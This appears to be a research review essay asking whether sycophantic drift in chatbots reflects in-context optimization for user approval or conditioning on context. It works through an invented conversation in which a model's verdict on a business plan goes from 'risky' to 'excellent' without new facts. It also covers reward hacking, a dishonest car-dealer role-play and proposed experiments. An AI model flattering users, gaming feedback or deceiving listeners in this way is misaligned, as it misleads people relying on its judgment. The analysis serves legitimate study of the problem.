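# Is Approval-Seeking in Conversation In-Context Optimization or Conditioning on Context?

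## The question and the background it needs

Sycophancy in a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is the tendency to accommodate a user's beliefs or wishes more than sound judgment warrants. Sycophancy often grows as a conversation goes on. Approval-seeking drift is a rise in agreement or praise over the turns of one conversation. The term describes only behaviour, and whether the model is actually seeking approval is disputed.

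In an invented conversation of ten turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply, a user shares a plan to leave a salaried job and open a bicycle repair shop that runs on monthly subscriptions. The user's savings would cover four months of rent, and the plan forecasts 300 subscribers by the end of the first year without justifying the figure. The model replies that the idea has charm but the plan is risky, because the money will probably run out before enough people subscribe. The user thanks the model warmly for the remark about charm and ignores the rest. The next reply says more about the charm before returning to the rent, and the user answers that they had hoped for something more constructive. By turn five, the model is describing the four months as "a tight but motivating runway", which the user calls the most helpful comment so far. The model calls the plan "strong" at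 turn seven and "excellent" at turn ten, when it also suggests a date for handing in notice. The user has added no new facts about the savings or the forecast since the first message, and has only responded warmly to praise and coolly to criticism.

It matters that the user supplied no new facts. Had the user mentioned in turn four that a nearby employer wanted subscriptions for 200 staff, a better verdict would have been an ordinary correction. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, counts a model as sycophantic when its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent stance "beyond any new evidence the user has supplied". *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, labels any change of answer after a scripted rebuttal as sycophancy, even when the revision is justified. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*,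 add that one should judge a revision by the support available at the time, so "excellent" was unwarranted even if the bicycle shop later prospers.

Researchers have measured drift of roughly this shape. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a judge to classify the model's position at each of the first five turns in 300 conversations with simulated users. The position stayed the same from the first turn to the fifth in only 31.5% of them, and in 26.6% it went from neutrality or refusal to agreement with the claim under discussion. Longer conversations have been studied less. *SPINE* (2026), which runs to 25 turns and fits each challenge to the model's last reply, describes behaviour under such pressure as underexplored. A user who keeps challenging the model is also a different test from one who only becomes warmer or cooler.

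On one reading of the bicycle-shop transcript, the model is seeking the user's approval. The user's reactions show which replies please them, and the next reply is warmer because a warmer reply is expected to get a warmer response. This is in-context optimization, which means choosing replies during a conversation because they are expected to raise some signal, without changing the model's weights.

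The rival reading is that the model is only conditioning. It produces the reply that the text so far makes probable, and the reply's expected effects play no part. The drift could then arise because the model gives too much weight to claims in the conversation, including the user's evident confidence in the plan. Revising an answer in light of information in the context, whoever supplied it, is called in-context updating, and Shapira and colleagues argue that deference to users' factual errors is a failure of this generally useful process. Alternatively, as compliments accumulate, the transcript may look like the record of an agreeable assistant, which makes another compliment the most likely continuation. In that case the model is enacting a persona, a character with stable traits, that the conversation has suggested.

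Some definitions of sycophancy already assume an answer to this question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the instructions to an automated rater describe a sycophantic model as one that "optimizes for user approval" and gives up truthfulness, safety or its proper role to get it. Under that wording, a model that drifted into the same behavior for any other reason would not be sycophantic. The dictionary sense also implies a motive, since a human sycophant flatters out of self-interest. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume nothing about motive, arguing that intent is rarely observable. Their definition is safer here because it leaves open whether the model is optimizing for approval or conditioning on context.

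### How a model comes to give a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far; weights)

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that training has set. The model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply takes some hundreds of these steps.

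A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues documents. Given the first half of a quarrel, it will probably write the second half rather than help either party. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In a common form, people compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as this reward model or a test program that checks computer code.

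People tend to like hearing that they are right. Shapira and colleagues summarize studies in which both human raters and reward models gave higher scores to replies that affirmed the user, so training rewarded agreeing with users even when they were factually wrong. When Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers in the field, 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The survey measured informed opinion, so the experimental evidence needs to be considered separately.

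After post-training, when people use the model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, so nothing the bicycle-shop user writes changes them. Each turn instead changes the text in the context window, which is the span of tokens the model can use to compute the next one. For recent leading models, the window can exceed a million tokens, according to Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Their 38 participants, who used a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, averaged about 34,000 tokens each, so an entire ten-turn chat fits easily.

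A model can learn without any change to its weights, by picking up a pattern from the text in front of it and applying it a few lines later. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards change the weights, with in-context methods that let a model "change its policy within a single context window" as feedback accumulates there. Both readings are therefore consistent with the weights staying fixed during the bicycle-shop conversation. Every reply is also, mathematically, a draw from a probability distribution given the text so far, but this fits both readings too, because it is true of any language model output, including one the model arrived at by working out how to please somebody. The readings differ over how the model computes the reply from the text, and whether an expectation of the user's response helps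 determine it.

### The kinds of sycophancy

The model could accommodate the bicycle-shop user too much in several ways. If the user insisted that most new shops have four months of rent in reserve, and the model dropped its correct belief that they don't, that would be factual deference. Calling an unsupported forecast "excellent" would be inflated feedback. Telling the user they are right to resent friends who doubt the plan, without knowing what the friends said, would be social validation.

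Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Most of the papers, 44, covered open capitulation on verifiable claims. Twelve covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one covered subtler responses to the user as a person, such as lowered standards. Specialists also do not fully agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. On the survey's scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise scored 1.74, clearly sycophantic, but language that merely conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral.

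A model can do well on one kind and badly on another. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Praise has its own profile too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score it as the amount by which the praise in a reply exceeds the praise the occasion warrants:

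excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

The better a user's contribution is relative to what one would expect of them, the more praise it warrants. Strong encouragement for solving a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning and 1.3% on economics questions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% on moral reasoning. The gap between the two subjects may matter for the bicycle shop, since a business plan's merits are largely a matter of judgment.

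It also limits what any single experiment can establish. Much of the evidence on the two readings concerns factual deference, because factual questions allow the cleanest tests, where the experimenter knows the right answer. The drift in the example is mostly inflated feedback, and an explanation that works for factual deference may not apply to it.

Figures from deployed systems mix the kinds of sycophancy together. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a classifier that looked for willingness to push back, steadiness under challenge, praise in proportion to merit, and frankness. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), its report on personal guidance gives a sycophancy rate of 9% of conversations overall, but 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Ye and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which the rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and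 9% in those without pushback. People may push back more on subjects where the rate is already high, so this comparison alone cannot show that pushback causes sycophancy.

### Optimized for approval, or optimizing for it

Two questions about approval are easy to confuse: whether training shaped the weights so that replies people approve of became more likely, and whether the model, with its weights now fixed, chooses replies by their expected effect on this user's approval. Shapira and colleagues report an account from earlier work in which preference training "teaches models to seek user approval". This implies that the answer to both questions is yes, without distinguishing between them.

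If the answer about training is yes, the model could still be using either of two quite different procedures, because the training score depends on the reply and both can produce the same reply. The first is a habit. When the text contains a disappointed user, the model softens its criticism and adds a compliment, because raters liked such replies and training strengthened the habit. The second is a forecast. The model estimates how this user would react to various replies and gives the one with the best expected reaction. Either procedure could have earned high marks in training, and either could change the model's assessment of the bicycle-shop plan from "risky" to "excellent" in ten turns.

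A restaurant that dismisses waiters with poor tips will end up with waiters who compliment the customer's choice of dish. Some of them will be thinking about the tip, while others grew up polite and kept their jobs because of it. The owner selected for tips in every case, so we can't tell from that what a given waiter is thinking.

The difference between a habit that reliably wins approval and a plan to win it matters when the user is unusual. For example, a customer might find compliments irritating and show it only by going quiet. A model acting out of habit would respond to this apparent disappointment with another compliment, but a model that used the earlier silences to predict the customer's reaction would not.

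The same general point comes up in debates about reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "is not, in general, that-which-is-optimized by RL agents". On its account, reward reinforces whatever computation led to it, and an agent need not adopt reward as a goal. A later note restricts the argument to a class of algorithms that includes PPO, which developers have used widely in post-training language models. The argument also allows that some trained systems might pursue reward, and reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to identify them. TurnTrout, the essay's author, notes in a follow-up that such reasoning does not strictly distinguish a system that values reward for itself from one that values it as a means to something else, and calls for more careful tests.

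If training did not reward approval-seeking, that would also leave open whether a model optimizes for approval within a conversation. For example, a model whose raters never rewarded flattery could be told in its prompt that its only task is to get five stars from each customer. It might well choose its words to get that rating.

### Reward hacking, in training and in context

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measured signal in a way that defeats the signal's purpose. In a standard example from OpenAI, recounted by McKee-Reid and colleagues, an agent in a boat-racing game collected checkpoint rewards indefinitely and never finished the race. The reward was supposed to measure how well the agent raced, but the agent learned in training to increase it without racing well. Researchers have described sycophancy in similar terms, with the rater's approval as the signal and a good answer as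 its purpose, though definitions of reward hacking differ.

In-context reward hacking arises from feedback inside the context, while the weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays using scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The second copy's scores rose well above the human graders' scores, and the graders thought the last round of essays had got worse. But the label alone does not show that a model was pursuing the score. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also apply it to models that abandon a correct computer program after receiving a false test result, which a model might do simply because it treated the result as true.

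If the bicycle-shop model is optimizing for approval, its drift belongs with in-context reward hacking, and the natural fix is to change which signals it optimizes for or receives. If it is conditioning on context, the fix has to change how it weighs claims or which persona it adopts, and a crude fix could make it less likely to accept valid corrections, as Shapira and colleagues warn.

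## Theory: what each reading claims and predicts

Each reading of the bicycle-shop conversation has a formal version, and comparing the two shows which experiments could distinguish them.

### Conditioning as inference about hidden causes

Every text has causes that do not appear in it. Somebody of a certain character wrote it in a certain situation, and a predictor that can work out the character and the situation will guess the next line better than one that can't. Let c stand for these hidden causes. A predictor that is unsure of c considers every possibility and weights each by its probability:

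p(reply | context) = sum over c of [ p(reply | c, context) × p(c | context) ]

Here p(c | context) is the probability of a character or situation c given the conversation so far, and p(reply | c, context) is the probability of the reply if c is the real one. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives this formula in describing a prominent theory of how models trained only to predict text learn from their prompts. On that theory, the model infers the hidden variable c from the context and then uses it to predict what comes next.

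Suppose that only two characters could be answering the bicycle-shop user. An agreeable assistant writes a warm reply 90% of the time, and a frank one does so 60% of the time. Before the conversation starts, the probability of the agreeable assistant is 0.30. A warm reply is 1.5 times as likely to come from the agreeable assistant, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds of the agreeable assistant after n warm replies = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.5ⁿ

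After five agreeable turns, the probability of the agreeable assistant is about 0.76, and after ten it is about 0.96. The chance that the next reply will be warm rises from 0.69 at the start to 0.83 after five turns and 0.89 after ten. The calculation doesn't depend on what the user will do next, so the replies drift toward warmth without any goal.

This mechanism can't make a warm reply more likely than it would be from the warmest character in the mixture, so in the example the chance never passes 0.90. The model can move from calling a plan "risky" to calling it "excellent" only if it already gives some probability to an assistant who would call such a plan excellent.

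The calculation also assumes ten warm replies, which a perfect predictor would not reliably produce on its own. Its first reply would be critical 31% of the time, lowering the probability of the agreeable assistant from 0.30 to about 0.10, while a warm first reply would raise it to about 0.39. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is still 0.30, and the same holds at every later turn. If the model's own replies were the only evidence, some conversations would settle on the agreeable assistant and more would settle on the frank one, with no overall trend. A general drift toward praise therefore needs another cause. The user's messages could be one, since thanks for compliments and coolness toward criticism may be more common in transcripts where the assistant is agreeable. A model that gives its own earlier wording too much weight could also drift.

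The hidden cause c can be a fact about the world or a fact about who is speaking, and these give two forms of conditioning. In updating on the claim, c is whether the plan is sound. The user's confidence is some evidence that it is, because people who have thought a plan through tend to be more confident. But ten expressions of confidence from the same person are weaker evidence than one from each of ten people. A model that treated all ten as new evidence, each with the same ratio of 1.5, would raise its probability that the plan is sound from 0.30 to 0.96, even though it learned nothing after the first message.

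When the model infers a persona, c is the kind of assistant that appears in the transcript. The model's verdict on the shop can then change while its estimate of the shop's chances stays the same. The two forms should have different side effects. If the model's estimate has shifted to match the forecast of 300 subscribers, it should repeat that forecast to a bank manager who asks for an honest opinion, but its feedback on the user's poetry should not become more favorable. If the model is enacting an agreeable assistant, it should praise the poetry too.

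In both forms, the model reasons back from the text to its causes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives the example that learning someone will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies the treasure was there yesterday. Similarly, a transcript with a contented user is evidence about the plan or the assistant. A model doing in-context optimization also has to reason forward, from a possible reply to the reaction it would get.

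### Choosing replies by the approval they will earn

In its simplest form, in-context optimization means choosing the reply with the highest expected approval:

chosen reply = the reply r that maximizes E[approval | r, context]

E is the expected value, which the model has to estimate, and the user's earlier reactions are its best evidence about this particular user. To apply this rule to the bicycle-shop conversation, suppose the model starts as if it had already seen four users react to criticism, three of whom welcomed it, and four react to praise, two of whom welcomed it. Expected approval is then 0.75 for criticism and 0.50 for praise, so the first reply is mostly a warning about the rent, with a passing remark about the idea's charm.

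The user thanks the model for the remark and ignores the warning. If the model counts this as a success for praise and a failure for criticism, the expected approval for each is three out of five, or 0.60, and the second reply contains some of each. The user then says they had hoped for something more constructive, and expected approval for criticism falls to 0.50. From turn three onward, praise is the better choice. If the user responds warmly to praise in each of the next seven turns, expected approval for praise reaches 0.83 by turn ten.

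The user's warmth increases praise under both readings. A model inferring a persona uses the warmth as evidence of what sort of assistant is speaking, while an optimizing model uses it to measure how much approval praise brings. Both could produce identical transcripts, so reading more transcripts of this kind would not settle the question.

Approval need not be the only thing that counts. A model could weigh it against accuracy:

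value of a reply = accuracy + λ × expected approval

The number λ sets how much accuracy the model would give up for a given gain in approval. If λ is zero, the user's expected reaction makes no difference. If λ is small, the model will flatter mainly where flattery reduces accuracy only a little, as with a business plan whose merits are a matter of judgment, and will stay accurate on arithmetic. A model that rejects a false sum but praises a weak plan could therefore still be seeking approval.

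Optimizers can also differ in their time horizon. One that optimizes for approval over the whole conversation might risk a cool reaction from the user early on to find out whether they would prefer something it has not yet tried, while one that optimizes only for the next reaction will never take that risk.

### A habit that neither infers nor aims

A third possibility is that the model learned in training to soften criticism whenever a user sounds disappointed. This habit would not require the model to estimate who is speaking, whether the plan is sound or how the user will respond. Hubinger and colleagues include a similar possibility, "a loose collection of heuristics", in their list of things a language model might be.

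Such a habit can produce drift because each reply builds on the last. Suppose half of the first reply is critical, and the habit is to cut that share by a third whenever the user sounds disappointed. The share falls to a third after one disappointed message and to about 15% after three. If the habit also leaves the share unchanged whenever the user sounds pleased, it never rises again.

A habit fits the broad definition of conditioning, since it does not depend on the reply's expected effects. It does not usefully fit the mixture formula, because the model is not weighing evidence about hidden causes. This affects how far the behaviour spreads. A model that infers a persona should respond to any evidence about the speaker's character, including kinds of evidence absent from training. A habit should depend on cues that resemble those in its training, such as "I was hoping for", so it could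 fail to appear when a user expresses the same disappointment in an unfamiliar way.

### The persona selection model and its forerunners

The persona form of conditioning is the most fully developed. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both an animal pursuing a goal and a rock but have no goals themselves. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and attributed any goals in the text to the characters.

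A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a predictor can learn to model different characters from text alone. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time.

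The network had learned to infer the author, and the inference affected what it wrote next. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole was not an agent with beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another, but that it could imitate such an agent when given the right internal state. The invented world is much simpler than a real conversation, because its authors fall into three fixed types and never react to a reader. The experiment therefore supports the idea of inferring a persona but doesn't show that this inference causes drift in a chatbot.

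In a dialogue, the reader can steer the character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model holds a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then regenerates it, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier reply, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, the bicycle-shop model need not have been a flatterer from the start, and ten turns may have ruled out most of the alternatives. Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models and say it is unclear how well this account applies after post-training.

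*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, extends this idea to post-trained models. It does not claim that the general idea is new, and it credits all three of these forerunners, among others. In its account, pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant. If training rewards a reply, versions of the Assistant that would have given it become more probable, and the others become less so. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. The paper gives the same explanation for why a prompt full of examples of compliance can make a model less likely to refuse.

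On this account, sycophantic training and a flattering conversation each cause part of the drift, even though the model never pursues approval. Suppose that the agreeable assistant had a probability of 0.05 before post-training, and that raters who liked agreement raised it to 0.30. Ten agreeable turns then take the probability from 0.30 to 0.96. Without the raters' influence, the same ten turns would take it from 0.05 to only 0.75, and it would still be below 0.30 after five.

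Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for everything the model does. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about what one prefers. On what they call the operating-system view, all agency belongs to the personas, and the model merely runs them. On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster used in jokes about language models, the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to further those aims.

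An intermediate position, the router view, is the most relevant to approval. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with a repertoire of personas that has been trained to keep users engaged. The model keeps estimating how likely it is that the user is getting bored, and switches persona when the estimate gets too high. The system as a whole pursues the user's attention, even if no persona wants it. A similar mechanism could produce approval-seeking in the bicycle-shop conversation. Every reply would come from a persona that sincerely holds the opinion it expresses, but the model would have picked that persona because the user liked the last one.

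They also describe a narrative view, in which the model predicts a story as well as a character. A story can develop in a way that none of its characters intends. If the transcript reads like the start of a story about an adviser who gradually loses all independence, more flattery is a likely continuation. This drift would come from conditioning, even though no fixed trait of the Assistant would explain it.

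The evidence they collect counts against the most extreme positions. In one experiment they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the user's side of a conversation, in which the user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which selected the harmless task, and 1% to "tails". Across 50 versions of the prompt, the model before post-training typically put both outcomes near 50%. Pure prediction gives no reason to favor the outcome the Assistant would like, so post-training had added something. But the result concerns the Assistant's preferences between tasks and doesn't directly show whether the model seeks a user's approval.

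Against the shoggoth view, Marks and colleagues observe that post-trained models usually go back to ordinary text prediction outside a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file. They expect post-training mostly to reuse personas, because a model that can already simulate helpful people has little need to develop a new kind of agency from scratch. But they say that much more post-training could change this, and they are uncertain which view is right.

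### When the predicted character wants approval

In the mixture formula, c can be any kind of character, including an assistant who studies each user and says whatever will please them. To predict what that character says next, the model has to compute what would please this user, which is the calculation that defines in-context optimization. A predictor that enacts an approval-seeker will therefore behave like an optimizer.

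Shanahan and colleagues describe such a case. A base model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. Its replies would depend on what each listener knows, even though nobody trained it to sell cars. Once role-play has real effects, they write, the distinction between merely playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". The essay *Janus Simulators* similarly describes a pure simulator as posing little danger, but warns that one trained with human feedback may successfully simulate an agent with dangerous goals.

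Training on approval could make this character more likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that developers reward for producing images people find beautiful. The model might learn the general concept of beauty, learn the tastes of its particular raters, or learn to predict a sycophantic human who wants the raters' approval. All three could earn equally high rewards, so the reward alone does not determine which one the model learns.

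The mathematics does not separate the readings either. In many forms of post-training, developers reward the model but penalize it for moving too far from the pre-trained model. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof that, in the ideal case, this amounts to Bayesian updating, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence:

trained probability of a reply ∝ pre-trained probability × exp(reward / β)

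The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. A procedure for maximizing reward thus has the same solution as a procedure for conditioning on evidence. Something similar can happen within one conversation. A model could condition on the assumption that the user will approve:

p(reply | context, user approves) ∝ p(reply | context) × p(user approves | reply, context)

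The last factor is a forecast of the user's reaction to each possible reply. The formula describes conditioning in the mathematical sense, but a model that followed it would choose replies partly for their expected effect, and so would be optimizing in the sense that matters here.

### Two accounts of learning from context

Researchers also use the words "inference" and "optimization" when they study in-context learning, which is how models pick up patterns from a prompt. Their work doesn't settle which reading is correct, because it concerns how a model fits its predictions to the context, and that is compatible with either reading.

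One account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that in-context learning can arise when the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. *Position* (2024) describes how each document is generated. A concept is chosen at random, and it determines how the generator moves between states as it writes the document. After training, the model is given a prompt with several examples that share one concept. In "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", the shared concept is nationality, and a model that infers it can complete the next example. The mixture formula is the same as before, with a concept in place of a character.

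The other account treats in-context learning as gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by making many small corrections that reduce its error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a model can carry out something equivalent to such corrections while reading its prompt, without altering its weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) develops the idea for sequences. Suppose the context contains the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, and the model assumes that each number is some multiple W of the one before. It can look for the W that makes this error as small as possible:

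error(W) = (2 − W × 1)² + (4 − W × 2)² + (8 − W × 4)²

The error is zero when W is 2, so the next number should be 16. A single correction of the right size is enough to move W from 0 to 2.

Researchers call a learned procedure like this a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer that training has produced inside the model. The procedure minimizes the mismatch between its predictions and text already in the context, so the term does not by itself support the approval-seeking reading. In the bicycle-shop conversation, the procedure would get better at predicting that praise leads to thanks. An optimizing model could use that prediction to choose its next reply, while a conditioning model could use it just to continue the transcript.

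It is also unclear how far the gradient-descent account applies to real chatbots. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* says its findings on simplified models probably explain only a limited part of a complex process. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer model learns to take one gradient-descent step if its training data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not learn plain gradient descent. The original Bayesian result likewise depends on artificial training text. Even if one of these accounts were exactly right for the largest models, it would describe how they learn from a user's reactions but not what they do with that knowledge.

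### The difference that remains

The readings differ on whether the model's reply depends causally on a belief about the approval it will get. A test would change only the model's expectation of how the user would react to praise and hold its other inferences fixed. If the reply would change, the model is optimizing for approval to some extent. Otherwise, it is conditioning on context or acting out of habit.

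By this standard, a model enacting an approval-seeking character is optimizing, because the character's forecasts affect the reply. The remedy depends partly on whether the seeking belongs to a persona or to something outside it, such as a router. Strong evidence that the assistant is a blunt auditor should displace an approval-seeking persona, but a router trained to win approval might bring in the auditor only while the user enjoys being audited. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's behaviour with that of humans, since a model that acts much more like a coherent agent than people do is probably not just predicting a person, though they caution that it might still be predicting an unusually agentic character. They also describe how training could blur the distinction between predicting an agent and acting as one. A model that begins by predicting a helpful agent might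 lose most of that prediction and keep only the part that plans, which it would then use directly to choose its own outputs.

An experimenter usually has to change the text to change what the model expects, and the new text may also be evidence about the plan or the persona. For example, telling the model that the user hates flattery lowers the approval it should expect from praise, but also suggests a transcript in which the assistant is frank. Useful tests therefore use changes that should affect an optimizer strongly and a model that is conditioning very little, or the other way round.

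The simplest test is to vary who makes a claim and who will read the answer. If the optimistic forecast comes from a consultant whom the user distrusts, agreeing with it should no longer please the user, although the forecast may be just as good as evidence. If the reply will go only to the user's bank, flattering the user can't win their approval. Changing the audience is a weaker test than it looks, because a letter to a bank also calls for a more sober character.

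Varying the user's reactions can also help distinguish the two readings. Contingent feedback depends on what the model has just said, while yoked feedback copies the reactions from another conversation. Yoked feedback keeps the warm and cool messages in the same order, so a habit should respond to it as usual, but it no longer shows an optimizer which replies please the user. A message that happens to fit could still mislead an optimizer for a while, so the direction of drift over many turns is more informative than any single reply.

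A revaluation test changes the value of an outcome after the model has learned how to get it. For example, the user might reveal at turn eight that every effusive thank-you so far was sarcastic. An optimizer should then stop praising at once, without needing to try criticism first. The test has to change the value of the warmth itself, because a model that optimizes for warmth for its own sake would keep praising after an announcement that ratings are no longer being recorded.

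The remaining tests look for behaviour that an agreeable character would not normally show. An optimizer may explore, trying an unfamiliar kind of reply early on and dropping it if the user dislikes it. An optimizer that considers only the user's next reaction would not explore, so a lack of exploration is weak evidence against optimization. An optimizer may also find new ways to win approval. Suppose the user has mentioned in passing that they warm to people who correct their spelling. An approval-seeker would then point out a misspelling that an agreeable assistant would overlook. This test works only if the earlier replies contain no such corrections, since otherwise the model could be continuing a pattern.

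In the table, the column for in-context optimization includes models that enact an approval-seeking persona.

| What the experimenter varies | Updating on the claim | Inferring a persona | Trained habit | In-context optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Equally credible sources have equal effect | The user's own claims have more effect, since agreeing with them marks the assistant as agreeable | The model defers when the wording resembles a user's opinion in training | The model agrees when agreement would please the user, whoever made the claim |
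| Audience for the reply | The verdict stays the same, though the tone may change | The verdict changes if the new audience suggests a different character | The verdict stays the same while the cues do | The verdict moves toward what the new reader would approve of |
| Contingency of feedback | Yoked feedback has the same effect if it contains the same claims | Yoked feedback has a similar effect, perhaps weaker where it makes the transcript incoherent | Yoked feedback has the same effect | Drift follows whatever the user rewards, and weakens or loses direction under yoked feedback |
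| Revaluation | Little change, unless the news bears on the claim | Partial change, as the news competes with the earlier turns | Praise continues until a familiar cue stops it | Immediate change, with no need for trial and error |
| Exploration | None | Random variation only | None | Early trials of new kinds of reply, if the model looks several turns ahead |
| Novel means | Not used | Used only if the inferred character would use them | Not used | Used once the model has reason to expect approval from them |

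## Prompt experiments that vary who makes a claim and who sees the answer

Editing a sentence or two of a prompt is enough to change who makes a claim or who will read the reply. Shapira and colleagues made both kinds of edit in tests of four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They conclude that factual deference is a failure of in-context updating, and that explanations based on approval overstate the user's role. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second.

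### One false claim from several sources

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields. Shapira and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added one sentence endorsing a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. To find a tempting wrong option, they had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, score the choices and used the wrong option with the highest score. The tested model replied with a single letter.

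The added sentence always gave the same wrong option, but the source varied. In one version the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In others the user passed on the view of a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

Every kind of source changed some answers. Claims from experts and reference works did so far more often than the user's own beliefs, which did so somewhat more often than claims from a neutral third party. When a user reports what a textbook says without taking a side, the model has little reason to expect approval for agreeing with the textbook. The models must therefore have some tendency to treat claims in the prompt as evidence. When the user states a belief, approval-seeking may also affect the answer.

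When a user reported a result from the lookup tool that named the wrong option, most of the models moved nearly as far toward that option as when they received the tool's output directly. The same user had more influence when citing a lookup than when stating only a belief. Agreement should please the user about equally in both cases, so the difference favors the updating explanation.

Shapira and colleagues also put the two influences in conflict. In one prompt, a university professor backs one wrong option and the user says they believe another. The researchers swapped the options and the order of the two statements so that neither could explain the result. When the models changed their answer, they chose the more credible source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. An agreeable persona, or a model seeking the user's immediate approval, should have chosen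 the user's option. A model seeking later approval might have chosen the professor's, expecting the user to be grateful eventually for a correct answer.

These experiments used single messages. In a two-turn version, the model first answered correctly, and the user then asked "Are you sure?" and made the false claim. The broad pattern was the same, but the size of the effect varied by model and source. Adoption of the same wrong option on the same question correlated moderately between the two formats (0.49). Praise cannot build up over two turns, so this version tests how a model responds to a challenge and provides little evidence about drift.

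### How far a claim should move an answer

In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models that an independent source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging when they should have followed it.

Suppose that a question has ten options, and that a source with accuracy a spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones. If option D is right, the source names D with probability a. If another option is right, it names D with probability (1 − a)/9. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the source's endorsement favors D over any other option:

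likelihood ratio = a ÷ [(1 − a)/9] = 9a / (1 − a)

Suppose also that D is wrong, and that the model initially assigns probability 0.80 to the right answer, 0.05 to D and 0.15 to the other eight options together. The right answer is then 16 times as probable as D, so the endorsement should change the model's choice only if the likelihood ratio is above 16.

| Stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Right answer, after the claim | Option D, after the claim | Should the choice change? |
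|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.11 | No |
| 50% | 9 | 0.57 | 0.32 | No |
| 90% | 81 | 0.16 | 0.81 | Yes |

The model should switch to D once the source's accuracy passes 64%. It should lean somewhat toward D even when the source is only 20% accurate, because a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time. At 90%, a model that switches to D gets the question wrong but has reasoned correctly from what it knew.

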